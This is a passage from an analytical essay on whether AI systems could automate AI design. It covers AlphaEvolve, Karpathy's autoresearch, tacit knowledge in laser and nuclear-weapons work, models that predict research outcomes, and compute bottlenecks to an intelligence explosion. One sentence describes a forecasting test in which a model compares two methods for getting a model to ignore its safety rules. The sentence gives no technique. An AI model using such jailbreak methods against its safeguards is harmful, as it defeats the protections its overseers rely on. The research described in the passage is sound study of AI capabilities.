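5. Promising programs go into the database, and the cycle repeats.

The search space contains any code that could be written in the marked parts, which can run to hundreds of lines. FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system that used smaller models, needed millions of suggestions per problem, but Novikov and colleagues report that thousands are enough for AlphaEvolve. They also tested the system with parts removed one at a time. Results on a matrix-multiplication problem were worse without evolution, without background information in the prompt, and with only a small language model, so both the language model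 and the search contributed.

Google uses several other results from AlphaEvolve. A rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers otherwise idle capacity equal to an average of 0.7 per cent of the computing resources in its data centres. The researchers first tested the rule in a simulator, then on recent workloads that the search had not used. AlphaEvolve also sped up a program for attention, the core calculation in most language models, by 32 per cent, and human experts checked that the new version was correct for every possible input. In a TPU circuit, it found unnecessary bits to remove, although other design software independently caught them at a later stage.

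For matrix multiplication, AlphaEvolve redesigned a training procedure. Over 15 successive changes, it altered the optimizer, the starting values, the measure of error and the range of settings to try. AI researchers do similar work when they improve the training of a model. The redesigned procedure found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method needs. The optimizer it switched to, AdamW, was a standard one that people had invented and that the language model evidently knew about, but the combination and some of the other changes were new.

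According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), the system has since become a regular tool for designing TPUs. It took two days to find better rules for managing a cache, a store of recently used data. Similar work had taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models while improving the model's quality. These are Google DeepMind's own claims, and most concern efficiency. The company also credits AlphaEvolve with rapid progress on the building blocks of neural networks, which would matter more for the premise that a machine can master AI design, but it gives no figures.

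The loop from Gemini to AlphaEvolve and back to Gemini exists, but in 2025 Novikov and colleagues called its gains moderate and said that each round of feedback took months.

### Autoresearch

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, released *autoresearch*, a much simpler system that reduces the work to three files (Karpathy, 2026). The first prepares the data and measures the results, and nobody changes it during the search. The second contains the model, its optimizer and the training procedure, all of which an AI agent can change. The third contains plain-English instructions for the agent, which people edit.

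The agent changes the training file, trains a small language model for exactly five minutes and checks the score. It keeps the change if the score improves and otherwise discards it. This allows about twelve experiments an hour, or about a hundred overnight. The score is the number of bits per byte the model needs to encode text it has not trained on, so better prediction gives a lower score. Karpathy chose this measure because it doesn't depend on how the model splits text into words and word parts, so different designs can be compared.

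*'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran about 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger model. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), this model had 24 layers instead of 12, and the time it needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell 11 per cent, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. The gains therefore carried over to a larger model, which a five-minute experiment can't test. But both models were small, and the training code had only 630 lines. Karpathy admitted that the job would be far more complex for a leading company's models, though he called the remaining work "just engineering".

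The same training time was 3.04 hours at the end of January, according to a post by Karpathy that Willison (2026) quotes, so it had already fallen by a third before the agent's round began. Karpathy traced many of the improvements up to January to modded-nanogpt, a public project in which people compete to train a small model as fast as possible. In a second round he told the agent to look there for ideas, and the time fell again, to 1.65 hours. This time the agent also added new components to the network, some of which helped. The agent wrote and tested the code, but Karpathy had pointed it to ideas that people had already found promising.

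Some critics thought Karpathy had rediscovered AutoML, the automation of choices such as a model's structure and settings, which large companies had used for years. He replied that older architecture search was "totally useless by comparison", since his agent can write any code, learn from its previous experiments and search the internet. He has a point about the proposer and the search space, because nobody had to list the options in advance. But he uses the same kind of evaluator as Zoph and Le, which trains each candidate briefly and measures how well it predicts held-back data.

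The five-minute limit also favours changes that help early in training. One that slows learning at first but gives a better model after a week would look like a failure. Karpathy noted that the search finds the best model for a particular machine within that time, and the method that produces it is not always the best way to train a model. Tobias Lütke, the head of the software company Shopify, reported a 19 per cent improvement after the agent ran 37 experiments overnight on one of his company's models. This suggests the method can work outside Karpathy's own project, though a single social media post is weak evidence.

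### Who sets up the search

People still set up these searches, and this can take a lot of work. In *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to calculations on encrypted data, a programmer supplies expert instructions, a starting program and an evaluator. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the user also typically provides the evaluator. Google DeepMind said in its 2025 announcement that its researchers could set up most of their mathematical experiments in hours. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics, found that they spent many months discovering constraints and rewards that would guide it to valid solutions. They often learned what they should have asked for only when they saw the first results.

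These two accounts are compatible. A program can easily count how many spheres touch a central one without overlapping, and AlphaEvolve set a record on that problem in 11 dimensions. It is harder to write down every condition a useful answer must meet, since people may not notice a missing condition until the search returns an answer that violates it. This resembles the problems Rittel and Webber described, which nobody can fully state before trying to solve them.

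Researchers have automated some of the work of setting up a search. AlphaEvolve can have a language model write instructions for the search and can improve them by evolution. The results on the matrix-multiplication problem were worse when Novikov and colleagues switched this feature off. A language model can also grade qualities that are hard to measure with a formula, such as a program's simplicity. But these grades supplement the user's scoring function, and the researchers had not tuned the system to rely on them. They named the need for an automatic evaluator as AlphaEvolve's main limitation.

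Automatic search could also extend to the document that guides Karpathy's agent. He suggested that people would revise it over time to find the instructions that produce the fastest research progress, and an agent could presumably revise it instead. But each set of instructions would take a long time to test, as Lenat's heuristics did. If testing one set takes a night of a hundred experiments, comparing a hundred sets takes a hundred nights on one machine, while a hundred changes to the model can be tested in one night. Weco's AIDE² ran a search of this kind over its research agent's code, using tasks that people had chosen.

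A machine could choose its own search spaces and evaluators if it could judge which research ideas are worth testing. One company researcher told Field and colleagues that models had only recently become able to rank their own answers, and that this ability was one of the thresholds for self-improvement. Another participant, at a large technology company, wanted to see models get better at judging ideas in areas of machine learning whose papers they had not trained on, and said this might be enough to make an intelligence explosion seem closer.

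## Judgement that designers cannot put into words

A machine that chose its own search spaces and evaluators would need research taste, and people who have taste often can't explain it. The objection from tacit knowledge is that if good designers' judgement can't be written down as rules, nobody can program it into a machine, and even a machine that had read everything designers ever wrote would lack part of their skill.

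### Knowing more than we can tell

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". His best-known example is that we can recognise a friend's face in a crowd but usually can't say how. Polanyi thought scientists depend on the same kind of knowledge when they sense that a problem is promising before they have any evidence, which is a fair description of research taste.

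Some tacit knowledge could be stated but isn't. An engineer may always check her data for duplicates before training a model and never mention it, but she would if a colleague asked. In *Can AI Make Scientific Breakthroughs?*, Georgescu and Narayanamurti give the example of the reasons behind a design choice, which people often leave out of their records even though they could include them. Other tacit knowledge may be impossible to state, such as whatever lets the same engineer glance at a graph and feel that something is wrong.

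Better records would capture what designers could state but haven't, so the objection is strongest for skills that nobody could state. But it's hard to show that a skill can't be stated, because if one person fails to explain what she does, somebody else may still manage it later.

### Copying a laser

The best-known evidence that documents leave something out comes from *The TEA Set*, in which Collins (1974) followed the spread of the TEA laser, a gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory announced in 1970. In the summer of 1971 he found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and interviewed their members. Someone who had already built the simpler version could make another in a few days. Yet nobody he spoke to had succeeded from written sources alone, although several had tried. They learned by visiting or telephoning a laboratory with a working laser, or through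 someone who moved from one laboratory to another. Even then, the first attempt often failed. One British group built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't get it to work and gave up.

In Physics Today's *Q&A*, Collins explains how this could happen. The laser needed a big, heavy capacitor. The circuit diagram showed which parts to connect but not how far apart to put them, so anyone working from it would naturally put the capacitor on the bench. The wire to the top electrode would then be too long, and its inductance, or resistance to changes in current, too high for the laser to work. Visitors to another laboratory would have seen a metal frame holding the capacitor close to the electrode.

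This knowledge could be put into words, since the problem takes one sentence to state once somebody notices it. It went unstated because even people with working lasers didn't know which details mattered. One laboratory gave others equations for the shape of the electrodes and the impression that the shape had to be very precise. A British laboratory found the electrodes impossible to make. Another filed them roughly to shape using templates, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both of these lasers worked.

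Scientists could have explained some of the missing knowledge, but their laboratories were competing, and they told Collins that they answered visitors' questions without volunteering anything. Early articles served mainly to establish who had been first. A later article was much more thorough, with scale drawings and part numbers, but an American group that tried to follow it began by telephoning its authors, and changed the electrode material as a result.

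Collins also accepted that a laboratory might reinvent the laser without reading about it. A British and a French laboratory, apparently working independently, built the more advanced version no more than six months after the Canadians. People who can experiment may therefore recover tacit knowledge that nobody passes on to them, though this can take a long time. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes a Russian measurement of sapphire that Western scientists did not repeat until about 20 years later, and attributes at least part of the delay to tacit knowledge.

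### Designing nuclear weapons

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, later generations would partly have to reinvent nuclear weapons, even if they had all the documents. They based this argument on the history of weapons programmes and on interviews with nearly fifty current and retired members of the American weapons laboratories.

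In *Knowing Machines*, a collection that includes a version of the study, MacKenzie reports that the designers used simulation programs of up to a million lines. One designer thought the programs explained 95 per cent of the physics at best, and sometimes only half. A prediction was "pretty good" if the explosion came within 25 per cent of it. Designers used judgement to make up the difference, for example when deciding which parts of a program to trust or whether a scratch on a component mattered. One tried to write a secret textbook of everything he knew but had to abandon it because the knowledge was "too dynamic". New designers needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained. In the late 1980s the United States had only about fifty good designers.

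Designers of large AI models, too, predict the result of an expensive test from cheaper calculations that leave things out, and they learn from colleagues which predictions to believe.

But this evidence is weaker than it looks. The designers were describing their own importance, and those who wanted to keep testing bombs had a reason to stress how much they learned from tests. The wartime history isn't clear evidence of tacit knowledge either. In 1942 the planners of the Los Alamos laboratory expected to need 38 scientists and assistants, and within three years its technical staff numbered about 3,000. But much of what they lacked at the start, such as a way to mould explosives without cracks, was something nobody yet knew.

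An experiment in the 1960s suggests the opposite. According to Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, the Livermore laboratory in California asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources. They produced a design, but nobody built it, and building was the stage where the laser builders had trouble. In AI, designing and building are much closer together, because most of a design is code that a computer can run as soon as it is written.

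After the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons, designers had to train their successors with simulations and old test data, and the training became more formal, according to the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson (2005). People seem able to write down more of a craft than they thought once they can no longer teach it the old way.

### Dreyfus's argument against rules

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that writing down more would never be enough, because experts don't use rules in the first place. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart divided the learning of a skill into five stages. Their examples include learning to drive:

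1. A novice follows rules about things that anyone can identify, such as changing gear at a certain speed.
2. An advanced beginner also uses signs learned from experience, such as the sound of the engine.
3. A competent driver chooses a goal and pays attention to whatever matters for it.
4. A proficient driver sees at once what matters, but still has to decide what to do about it.
5. An expert simply sees what to do.

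At the time, programmers were building "expert systems" by interviewing specialists and turning their answers into rules. Dreyfus argued that an expert who is asked for rules gives the ones she learned as a beginner and no longer uses, so the program will be no better than a competent beginner. As evidence, he and his brother had the chess master Julio Kaplan add up numbers he heard about once a second while playing at five seconds a move. Kaplan still did better than a slightly weaker master. This suggests he could play well without conscious calculation, but his brain might have been following rules without his awareness.

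Dreyfus had a second argument, which doesn't depend on what people notice about themselves. To use a rule, someone has to judge when it applies. If they use a second rule to judge that, they have to judge when the second rule applies, and so on. The rules must end somewhere, and he thought they end in skills that people acquire through practice.

### The unstated part of AI work

People who train large models have published a few records of what their judgement involves. Susan Zhang and colleagues at Meta released a logbook with their language model OPT-175B in 2022. Hardware failures forced them to restart training by hand at least 35 times in two months. When the model's error suddenly shot up, they went back to a saved copy, reduced the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the model, and tried again. They gradually learned to pick a good place to restart by watching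 two measurements inside the model. They also tried a simpler optimizer, saw that learning had stalled and switched back.

In the same year, Aakanksha Chowdhery and colleagues at Google saw about 20 such jumps while training their model PaLM. After a jump, they went back roughly 100 steps and skipped the next few hundred batches of data, and the jump didn't recur. They could describe this remedy without knowing why it worked. Bad data couldn't be the whole explanation, because the same batches caused no trouble when training started from a different point.

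Debugging relies on similar experience. In a 2019 guide to training neural networks, Karpathy warned that they fail silently. A mistake in ordinary software often makes it crash, but a network with a mistake in its code may still learn, only slightly less well than it should. Experienced researchers suspect a bug when a result looks too good or a curve has an odd shape. Karpathy turned many of his own suspicions into a list of checks. In 2023, researchers at Google published a playbook on choosing settings because they found that experts rarely documented their methods.

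Designers used to rely more on judgement to choose settings for very large runs, since nobody can afford to try several versions of the biggest model. In 2022 Greg Yang and colleagues replaced part of that judgement with calculation. They described a way to scale up a network so that the best learning rate for a small version is also close to the best for a large one. They tuned a model with 40 million adjustable numbers and used the settings for one with 6.7 billion.

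Research taste has been harder to turn into a list or a formula. A researcher may drop an idea within seconds without thinking about why. Georgescu and Narayanamurti quote the economist W. Brian Arthur, who calls such knowledge "deep craft". It includes knowing what is likely to work, what to ignore and which colleague to ask. Collins later argued that some tacit knowledge belongs to a society rather than to any individual (Taber, 2013).

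### Learning from examples

The main reply to the objection is that machines no longer need anyone to state the rules. Programs learned to recognise faces, Polanyi's own example, from large numbers of labelled photographs. Like a human expert, a model can even be unable to explain how it reached an answer. In *I don’t think we are close to “AI scientists”*, Lee describes giving ChatGPT nine paragraphs of an unpublished essay he wrote in 2012. It named him as the author, but when he asked how it had identified him, it couldn't point to anything specific.

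Dreyfus's arguments are about rules that refer to meaningful things, such as the speed of a car or the safety of a king. A neural network follows rules in the sense that it does arithmetic, but nobody has to know which features of a situation matter and write them into it. Dreyfus largely accepted this, and in a 1988 essay he and Stuart wrote that networks might succeed where rules had failed. They now worried that a network would draw the wrong lesson from its examples unless it shared people's sense of what is relevant, which they thought might require a human body and human needs. They told a story, possibly a legend, about a network that seemed able to spot tanks in photographs but had learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones.

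The argument against rules therefore does not apply to systems that learn, but these systems need suitable examples or feedback. Published papers mostly describe ideas that worked. Georgescu and Narayanamurti point out that researchers almost never write up their failures, and that only about 35 per cent of the publications in one large database are free to read. Notebooks, logs and technical reports record more failures but are harder to find. A researcher who rejects an idea at once leaves no record of it, and taste may consist mostly of rejecting ideas.

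AI research nevertheless leaves more records than laser building did. Researchers do nearly all of it on computers, which can automatically save every change to the code, every setting and every training curve. AI companies have large private collections of such records. The logs rarely include the reasons for a decision, but a learner can do without them if it can see what researchers tried and how well it worked. Georgescu and Narayanamurti themselves attribute some of AI's success in mathematics to how formal and well documented the subject is. If they are right, AI research should be easier to learn from records than experimental physics, though not as easy as mathematics.

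*MLE-World* (2026) provides some direct evidence. The researchers trained a model on records of machine-learning programs and what happened when they ran. The model then predicted the results of other programs more accurately than much larger models that had only been given instructions, and used far less computing. Many of the scores were easy to guess from the task alone, but the causes of failure were not. Looking up a similar program's record rarely gave the right cause, because a one-line difference can produce a different error. The model did better than lookup, so it had probably learned something like a programmer's sense of what will go wrong.

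### Predicting which idea will work

Researchers have also tested taste more directly. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, asked whether a machine could tell which of two research ideas would work better. For example, it might have to choose between two methods of getting a model to ignore its safety rules. The test worked like this:

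1. The researchers collected pairs of methods that a single conference paper had compared, and had a language model describe each method without mentioning the results.
2. They counted a method as the winner if it did better on most of the paper's benchmarks.
3. They trained GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to name the winner in 6,000 pairs. They also let it search for earlier papers on related ideas.
4. They tested the system on 1,585 pairs in which at least one idea had appeared after GPT-4.1's training data ended.
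5. They gave 45 of the pairs, all on language processing, to 25 researchers in that field. Five people judged each pair, spending about nine minutes each.

| Who predicted | Pairs | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, by majority vote | 45 | 48.9% |
| Best expert on each topic | 45 | 60.0% |
| The system | 45 | 64.4% |
| The system | 1,585 | 77% |
| GPT-4.1 without the training | 1,585 | 51.9% |
| The system, on unpublished ideas | 33 | 63.6% |

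The experts as a group did no better than chance, so any taste they had wasn't much use to them here. They didn't agree much either. On average they sided with the majority 75 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for five people tossing coins.

The system's lead is less certain than it looks from the percentages. With only 45 pairs, its true accuracy on such questions could be anywhere from about 50 to 77 per cent. It beat the best experts by two pairs, although choosing those experts by their results on the same pairs made them look better than they were. On the unpublished ideas, which other researchers had spent about 103 hours each trying out, it got 21 of 33 right. Coin tossing would do at least that well about one time in twelve.

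The experts were also judging other people's ideas from summaries, whereas in their own projects they would know the details and could run a quick check. Every method in the test had been good enough for somebody to publish or use as a comparison. Experts may be much better at rejecting the hopeless ideas that never get that far, and this test wouldn't show it.

Like the network in the tank story, the system might have learned to recognise something other than a good idea. Wen and colleagues tested this by having a language model suggest 289 features that might bias the system's judgements, such as more complicated mathematics. On average, the system was right 81.3 per cent of the time when the winning idea had more of the feature and 68.5 per cent of the time when that idea didn't. So the system seems to rely partly on superficial features. The researchers say they can't rule out other features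 they didn't test.

When the researchers trained GPT-4.1 to write out its reasoning before answering, it scored about 48 per cent, compared with 77 per cent when it learned only which idea had won. They suspect that the explanations it was trained on, which GPT-4.1 had written itself, were often wrong. The more successful version had learned to pick winners without being able to say why they won, much as Polanyi would have expected of a good scientist.

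Other researchers have since trained much smaller models on pairs of ideas from public leaderboards (*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, 2026). In *TasteVal* (2026), a model sees a project's earlier experiments with their scores and has to predict the score of another experiment. This is closer to what a researcher does during a project, when a good prediction can make an experiment unnecessary. No prediction can be perfect, because two programmers may implement the same description slightly differently, and even the same code can give different results. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) uses a similar task, in which the model has to estimate how much a proposed change will help and distinguish between what it infers from similar experiments and what it infers about how the change works.

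These tests cover only part of research taste. Someone with good taste also notices that a benchmark no longer measures anything important, or that a puzzling result deserves a month of work. A model can't learn to make these judgements from records of which method scored higher.

### Learning from its own experiments

Lee's 2026 essay raises a different difficulty. He accepts that language models have plenty of implicit knowledge, but argues that they acquire nearly all of it in training. Scientists keep forming new hunches as they work. A model's connections stay fixed after training, and it can attend to only a limited amount of text at once. Agents get around this by writing notes for themselves. Lee compares them to an office that hires a different temporary worker every week and has each one leave careful notes for the next. Hunches that a worker can't put into words don't get into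 the notes, and Lee thinks original ideas usually begin as such hunches.

Models read quickly, as Lee admits, so they can use much longer notes than any human worker could. Longer notes help only with knowledge that the models can write down. His description still fits the agents in AIDE² and Karpathy's autoresearch. Those agents produced better code, but the judgement of the language models behind them did not improve.

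But the limit applies to a model between rounds of training, and developers can train it again. Wen and colleagues and *MLE-World* both trained models on the results of past experiments, and the models then made better predictions about new ones. Developers could do the same with an agent's own logs. The agent would then learn in batches, and each batch would take time and computing power. That could slow an intelligence explosion, but Good's argument doesn't require a single machine to learn continuously, and each successor needs training anyway.

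Tacit knowledge might then be easier to pass on between machines than between people. A weapons designer spent years working beside a senior colleague to acquire judgement that neither could fully describe, and those years trained only one person. Once a model has learned to predict the results of experiments, its developers can copy it any number of times without anyone having to explain how it makes its predictions.

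## Knowledge that only experiments supply

A model that can predict experimental results learned to do so from past experiments. Copying the model spreads that knowledge but adds no new results. Some critics of singularity arguments therefore object that designing intelligent systems is an experimental science, so thinking faster doesn't by itself yield better designs. The knowledge they have in mind differs from tacit knowledge because nobody has it yet.

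### Thinkism

In The Technium's *Thinkism*, Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired magazine, calls the mistake he sees in these arguments "thinkism", the belief that a mind can solve problems just by thinking about them well enough. He is responding to a scenario in which a new superhuman AI works out how proteins fold in a few hours, emails laboratories to order some and has a working nanodevice about two days later. Kelly argues that nobody could discover how cells age by reading everything biologists have published, because the publications don't contain enough of the right data. He adds that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider, and that most experiments on living things take days, months or years however fast the experimenter thinks.

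One step of the scenario has since partly come true. In 2020 DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins nearly as accurately as laboratory methods can measure them. A better way of analysing old data produced a great deal of new knowledge, but the program had to learn from more than 100,000 shapes that experimenters had determined over about five decades.

Kelly believed that thinking might be only a small part of science, and later made the milder claim that intelligence is only one factor in progress (Kelly, 2017). *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives thinking a much larger role. It models research effort as C^0.7 × P^0.3, where C is thinking and P is physical work and equipment. The 0.7 comes from American spending on research and development, about 70 per cent of which goes on labour. With P unchanged, ten times as much thinking produces about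 five times the research effort, and a thousand times as much produces about 126 times. The 0.7 may overstate the role of thinking, because some of the labour spending pays people to run experiments by hand. The formula also assumes that enough thinking can make up for any shortage of equipment, which Kelly denied.

His examples only partly apply to AI design. An AI experiment runs on a computer, so it doesn't have to wait for a cell to divide. But a biologist may hope to replace a slow experiment with a fast simulation, and AI researchers lack that shortcut because a training run is already a computation. Unless someone finds a way to get the same answer with less compute, they have to do the training run to learn what it will produce.

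A machine can run experiments too, so the need for them doesn't prevent it from mastering AI design. That need is a bigger problem for Chalmers's proportionality thesis. If design ability depends partly on how many experiments a designer can run, a designer with twice the intelligence and the same computers may be much less than twice as good at design.

### How much better choices could save

Researchers learn faster if they run more experiments, learn more from each one, or choose better ones. Intelligence helps directly with the last two. To see how much choosing better could help, suppose that one idea in 20 works and that a single experiment shows whether it does. A confirmed improvement then takes 20 experiments on average, though there is a 36 per cent chance that the first 20 will all fail. Judgement that raises the success rate to one in five cuts the average to five. Perfect judgement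 cuts it to one but no lower, because even a designer who is always right needs an experiment to confirm the improvement.

So in this example, better choices can speed up the work at most 20-fold. The limit depends on how often experiments succeed to begin with. Going by the figures in Fortune (2026), Karpathy's agent succeeded about once in 35 experiments, so with perfect choices it could have confirmed the same improvements in under two hours instead of two days. Weco's AIDE² accepted about one rewrite in 14, so its limit would be about 14-fold.

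Judging ideas also takes computing power, on the same kind of hardware that the machine needs for experiments. To reach a success rate of one in five, the designer in the example has to consider 20 ideas and reject 15 without losing the good one. If considering an idea takes a tenth as much computing power as testing it, considering all 20 and testing the remaining five takes as much as seven experiments. If it takes three quarters as much, the designer saves nothing compared with testing all 20.

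The calculation leaves out several factors, including the size of each improvement. One change that makes training 50 per cent faster is worth about as much as twenty that each make it 2 per cent faster. A designer who has better ideas, rather than just choosing well among ordinary ones, could therefore gain far more than a factor of 20. Failed experiments can also be informative, for example by ruling out a family of similar ideas. A researcher can put three changes into one run, which takes the average below one run per improvement if all three help and don't interfere with each other. But the success rate may fall as designers use up the easy ideas, and designers need new results to keep their judgement current as the field moves on.

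### Ideas before and after execution

Experts find it hard to tell from a description whether an idea will work. *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) measured how their opinions change once somebody has tried it. In an earlier study, reviewers had rated ideas for research on language models, and had preferred those from an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, to those from human experts. The new study randomly assigned 43 researchers one idea each. They spent an average of 103 hours carrying out the idea and writing a short paper, and could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Then 58 experts reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas had come from.

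| Average rating out of 10 | Human ideas before | Human ideas after | AI ideas before | AI ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas lost their lead because their ratings fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on all four measures. They ended up lower on all four, but with only 43 ideas, those final differences could be due to chance.

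Reviewers who had seen only the proposals often assumed that the methods would work. Once they had results, they noticed that some methods did no better than much simpler ones, used too much computing power or had not been compared with earlier work. Some of the agent's plans were also impractical. Six called for people, such as native speakers of various languages, to judge a model's answers, and the researchers used automatic grading instead. Leaving out those six ideas doesn't change the conclusions.

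The study supports Kelly's point, because experts learned things from the experiments that they hadn't foreseen from the descriptions. For most measures, their ratings before and after the experiments were only weakly related. The study is much weaker evidence that machines have bad ideas, because the model is now old, the ideas covered only new ways of prompting language models, and the experts who overrated them were human. The experiments mostly took up researchers' time, so an agent that could carry out such projects reliably would make them much easier to run.

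### Why small experiments can mislead

Changes to how a model learns cost more to test, so designers try them on small models first. The one-in-20 example assumed that an experiment gives the right answer, but a result from a small model applies to a large one only if the change's benefit doesn't depend on size.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that the benefit of some important changes depends on size. They compared the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older type it replaced. To reach a modest level of performance, the transformer needed 7.9 times less computing power than the LSTM. To reach a higher level, it needed 29 times less. Extending the trend to 2023 training budgets, they estimated that even an early transformer would need 352 times less.

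In their other example, small experiments misled researchers for about two years. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues worked out a rule for dividing a computing budget between making a model larger and training it on more text. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that the rule gave large models too little text. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the old and new rules are about equally efficient at the model sizes Kaplan's team tested, but that the new rule's advantage grows at larger sizes. By 2023, following the new rule reduced the computation needed by a factor of 3.7.

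In total, Gundlach and colleagues accounted for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. The transformer and the new rule provided 88 per cent of it, counting every doubling equally. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues had fitted a statistical model to the historical record and found this kind of dependence on size negligible. But better methods and bigger budgets arrived together, so their effects are hard to separate using statistics on past models.

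Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that a method could look worse in a small test but better in a large one. Suppose that method A has an error of 1.00 in a small test and method B has 1.05, and that each tenfold increase in computing power reduces A's error by 10 per cent and B's by 12 per cent. A still has the lower error with 100 times the computing power of the small test, but B has the lower error with 1,000 times. If B has a million times the computing power of the small test, A needs about 6.6 times as much as B to match it. A designer who tests both on small models and keeps the one with the lower error will discard the method that works better at large scale.

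The opposite mistake also happens. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many changes that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

Small experiments can still measure some improvements correctly. Gundlach and colleagues found that a group of more routine changes, such as better ways to keep the numbers inside a network in a suitable range, gave the same benefit at every size they tried. But the benefits overlap. If the gains from the separate changes, including the switch to the transformer, could simply be multiplied, together they would save a factor of 21.7 on a small model. They actually saved a factor of 7.9. So a designer has to test changes in combination as well as one at a time.

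The study has the weakness it warns about. Its largest model had only 29 million adjustable numbers, and Epoch AI points out that the researchers extended their trends across five orders of magnitude. The transformer's advantage might grow more slowly or faster in the range they couldn't test. They also ran no experiments on training data, which may account for much of the progress.

### Can research labour replace computing power?

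If careful thought can replace experiments, a large workforce of AI researchers could make rapid progress on existing computers. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is how much a firm changes its mix of two inputs when their relative price changes. The inputs are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case more of one is of limited use without more of the other.

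For example, suppose that labour and computing power count equally, and a firm gets 100 times as much labour but no more computing power. If σ is 2, its research effort rises about 30-fold. If σ is 0.5, its research effort almost doubles, and no amount of labour could more than double it.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ from the staff, wages and computing costs of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When they measured research computing power by the number of calculations, σ was 2.58, so labour and computing power were strong substitutes. When they measured it by the number of experiments a firm could run on models nearly as large as its largest, σ was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that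 extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

The same history can support both answers. Suppose that wages double, the price of a calculation falls to a tenth of what it was, and the largest models come to need 100 times as many calculations. Relative to labour, a calculation is now 20 times cheaper, but a full-sized experiment is five times more expensive. Suppose also that firms spend a growing share of their research budgets on computing. If research depends on the number of calculations, firms have switched towards something that became cheaper, but if it depends on full-sized experiments, they are paying more for something they can't do without.

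The data can't settle which measure is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each for one firm in one year. They also had to assume that every firm always used one third as much computing power for research as for training, because they had a figure only for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption determines the number of full-sized experiments, so the second estimate could be badly wrong, as they acknowledge. The first estimate isn't secure either. Although they describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, on the other side of the dividing line, when they calculated the price of computing another way.

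The answer matters a great deal to an intelligence explosion that must rely on better software. In Whitfill and Wu's model, if σ is below 1, the explosion happens only if each improvement makes the next one considerably easier to find. They consider this implausible, since human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion. If σ is above 1, an explosion is possible but still requires good enough returns to research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* does not model shortages of computing power for experiments, so its conditions for an explosion apply only when experiments have enough.

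### The bitter lesson

Both sides can find support in *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay in which Sutton (2019) argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use more computation had beaten methods built on human knowledge. The chess computer that defeated Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess. About 20 years later, search and learning from self-play succeeded in Go. In speech recognition, statistical methods outperformed systems that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Sutton wrote that each time, the built-in knowledge had helped at first and then held researchers back.

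This is encouraging for the design premise. If programs could do without experts' insight into chess or speech, a machine designer may be able to find good designs by search and learning, without human insight into intelligence. Sutton wanted researchers to build agents that can make discoveries themselves, instead of building in what people have already discovered.

Sutton's general methods won because computation kept getting cheaper. He noted that if the available computation were constant, using human knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve a system. An intelligence explosion that relied on software alone would face roughly those conditions. His history is therefore a reason to doubt that clever design can make up for a shortage of computing power, though we can't infer from it what a designer far better than people could do with a fixed supply. People also had to invent the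 general methods. One of these was the transformer, which became more valuable as computing power grew.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and expected another age of research from 2026, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever’s November 2025 interview* (2025). If he is right, good ideas should matter more than they did in the years that Whitfill and Wu mostly studied.

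### Getting more from each experiment

Defenders of an intelligence explosion can accept that machines would still need experiments and argue that better designers would need fewer or cheaper ones. The most straightforward way to achieve this is to choose experiments better, and models trained on past results can already predict some outcomes. Si and colleagues suggest using such models to filter new ideas before anyone carries them out, and feeding real experimental results back into the search for better ideas.

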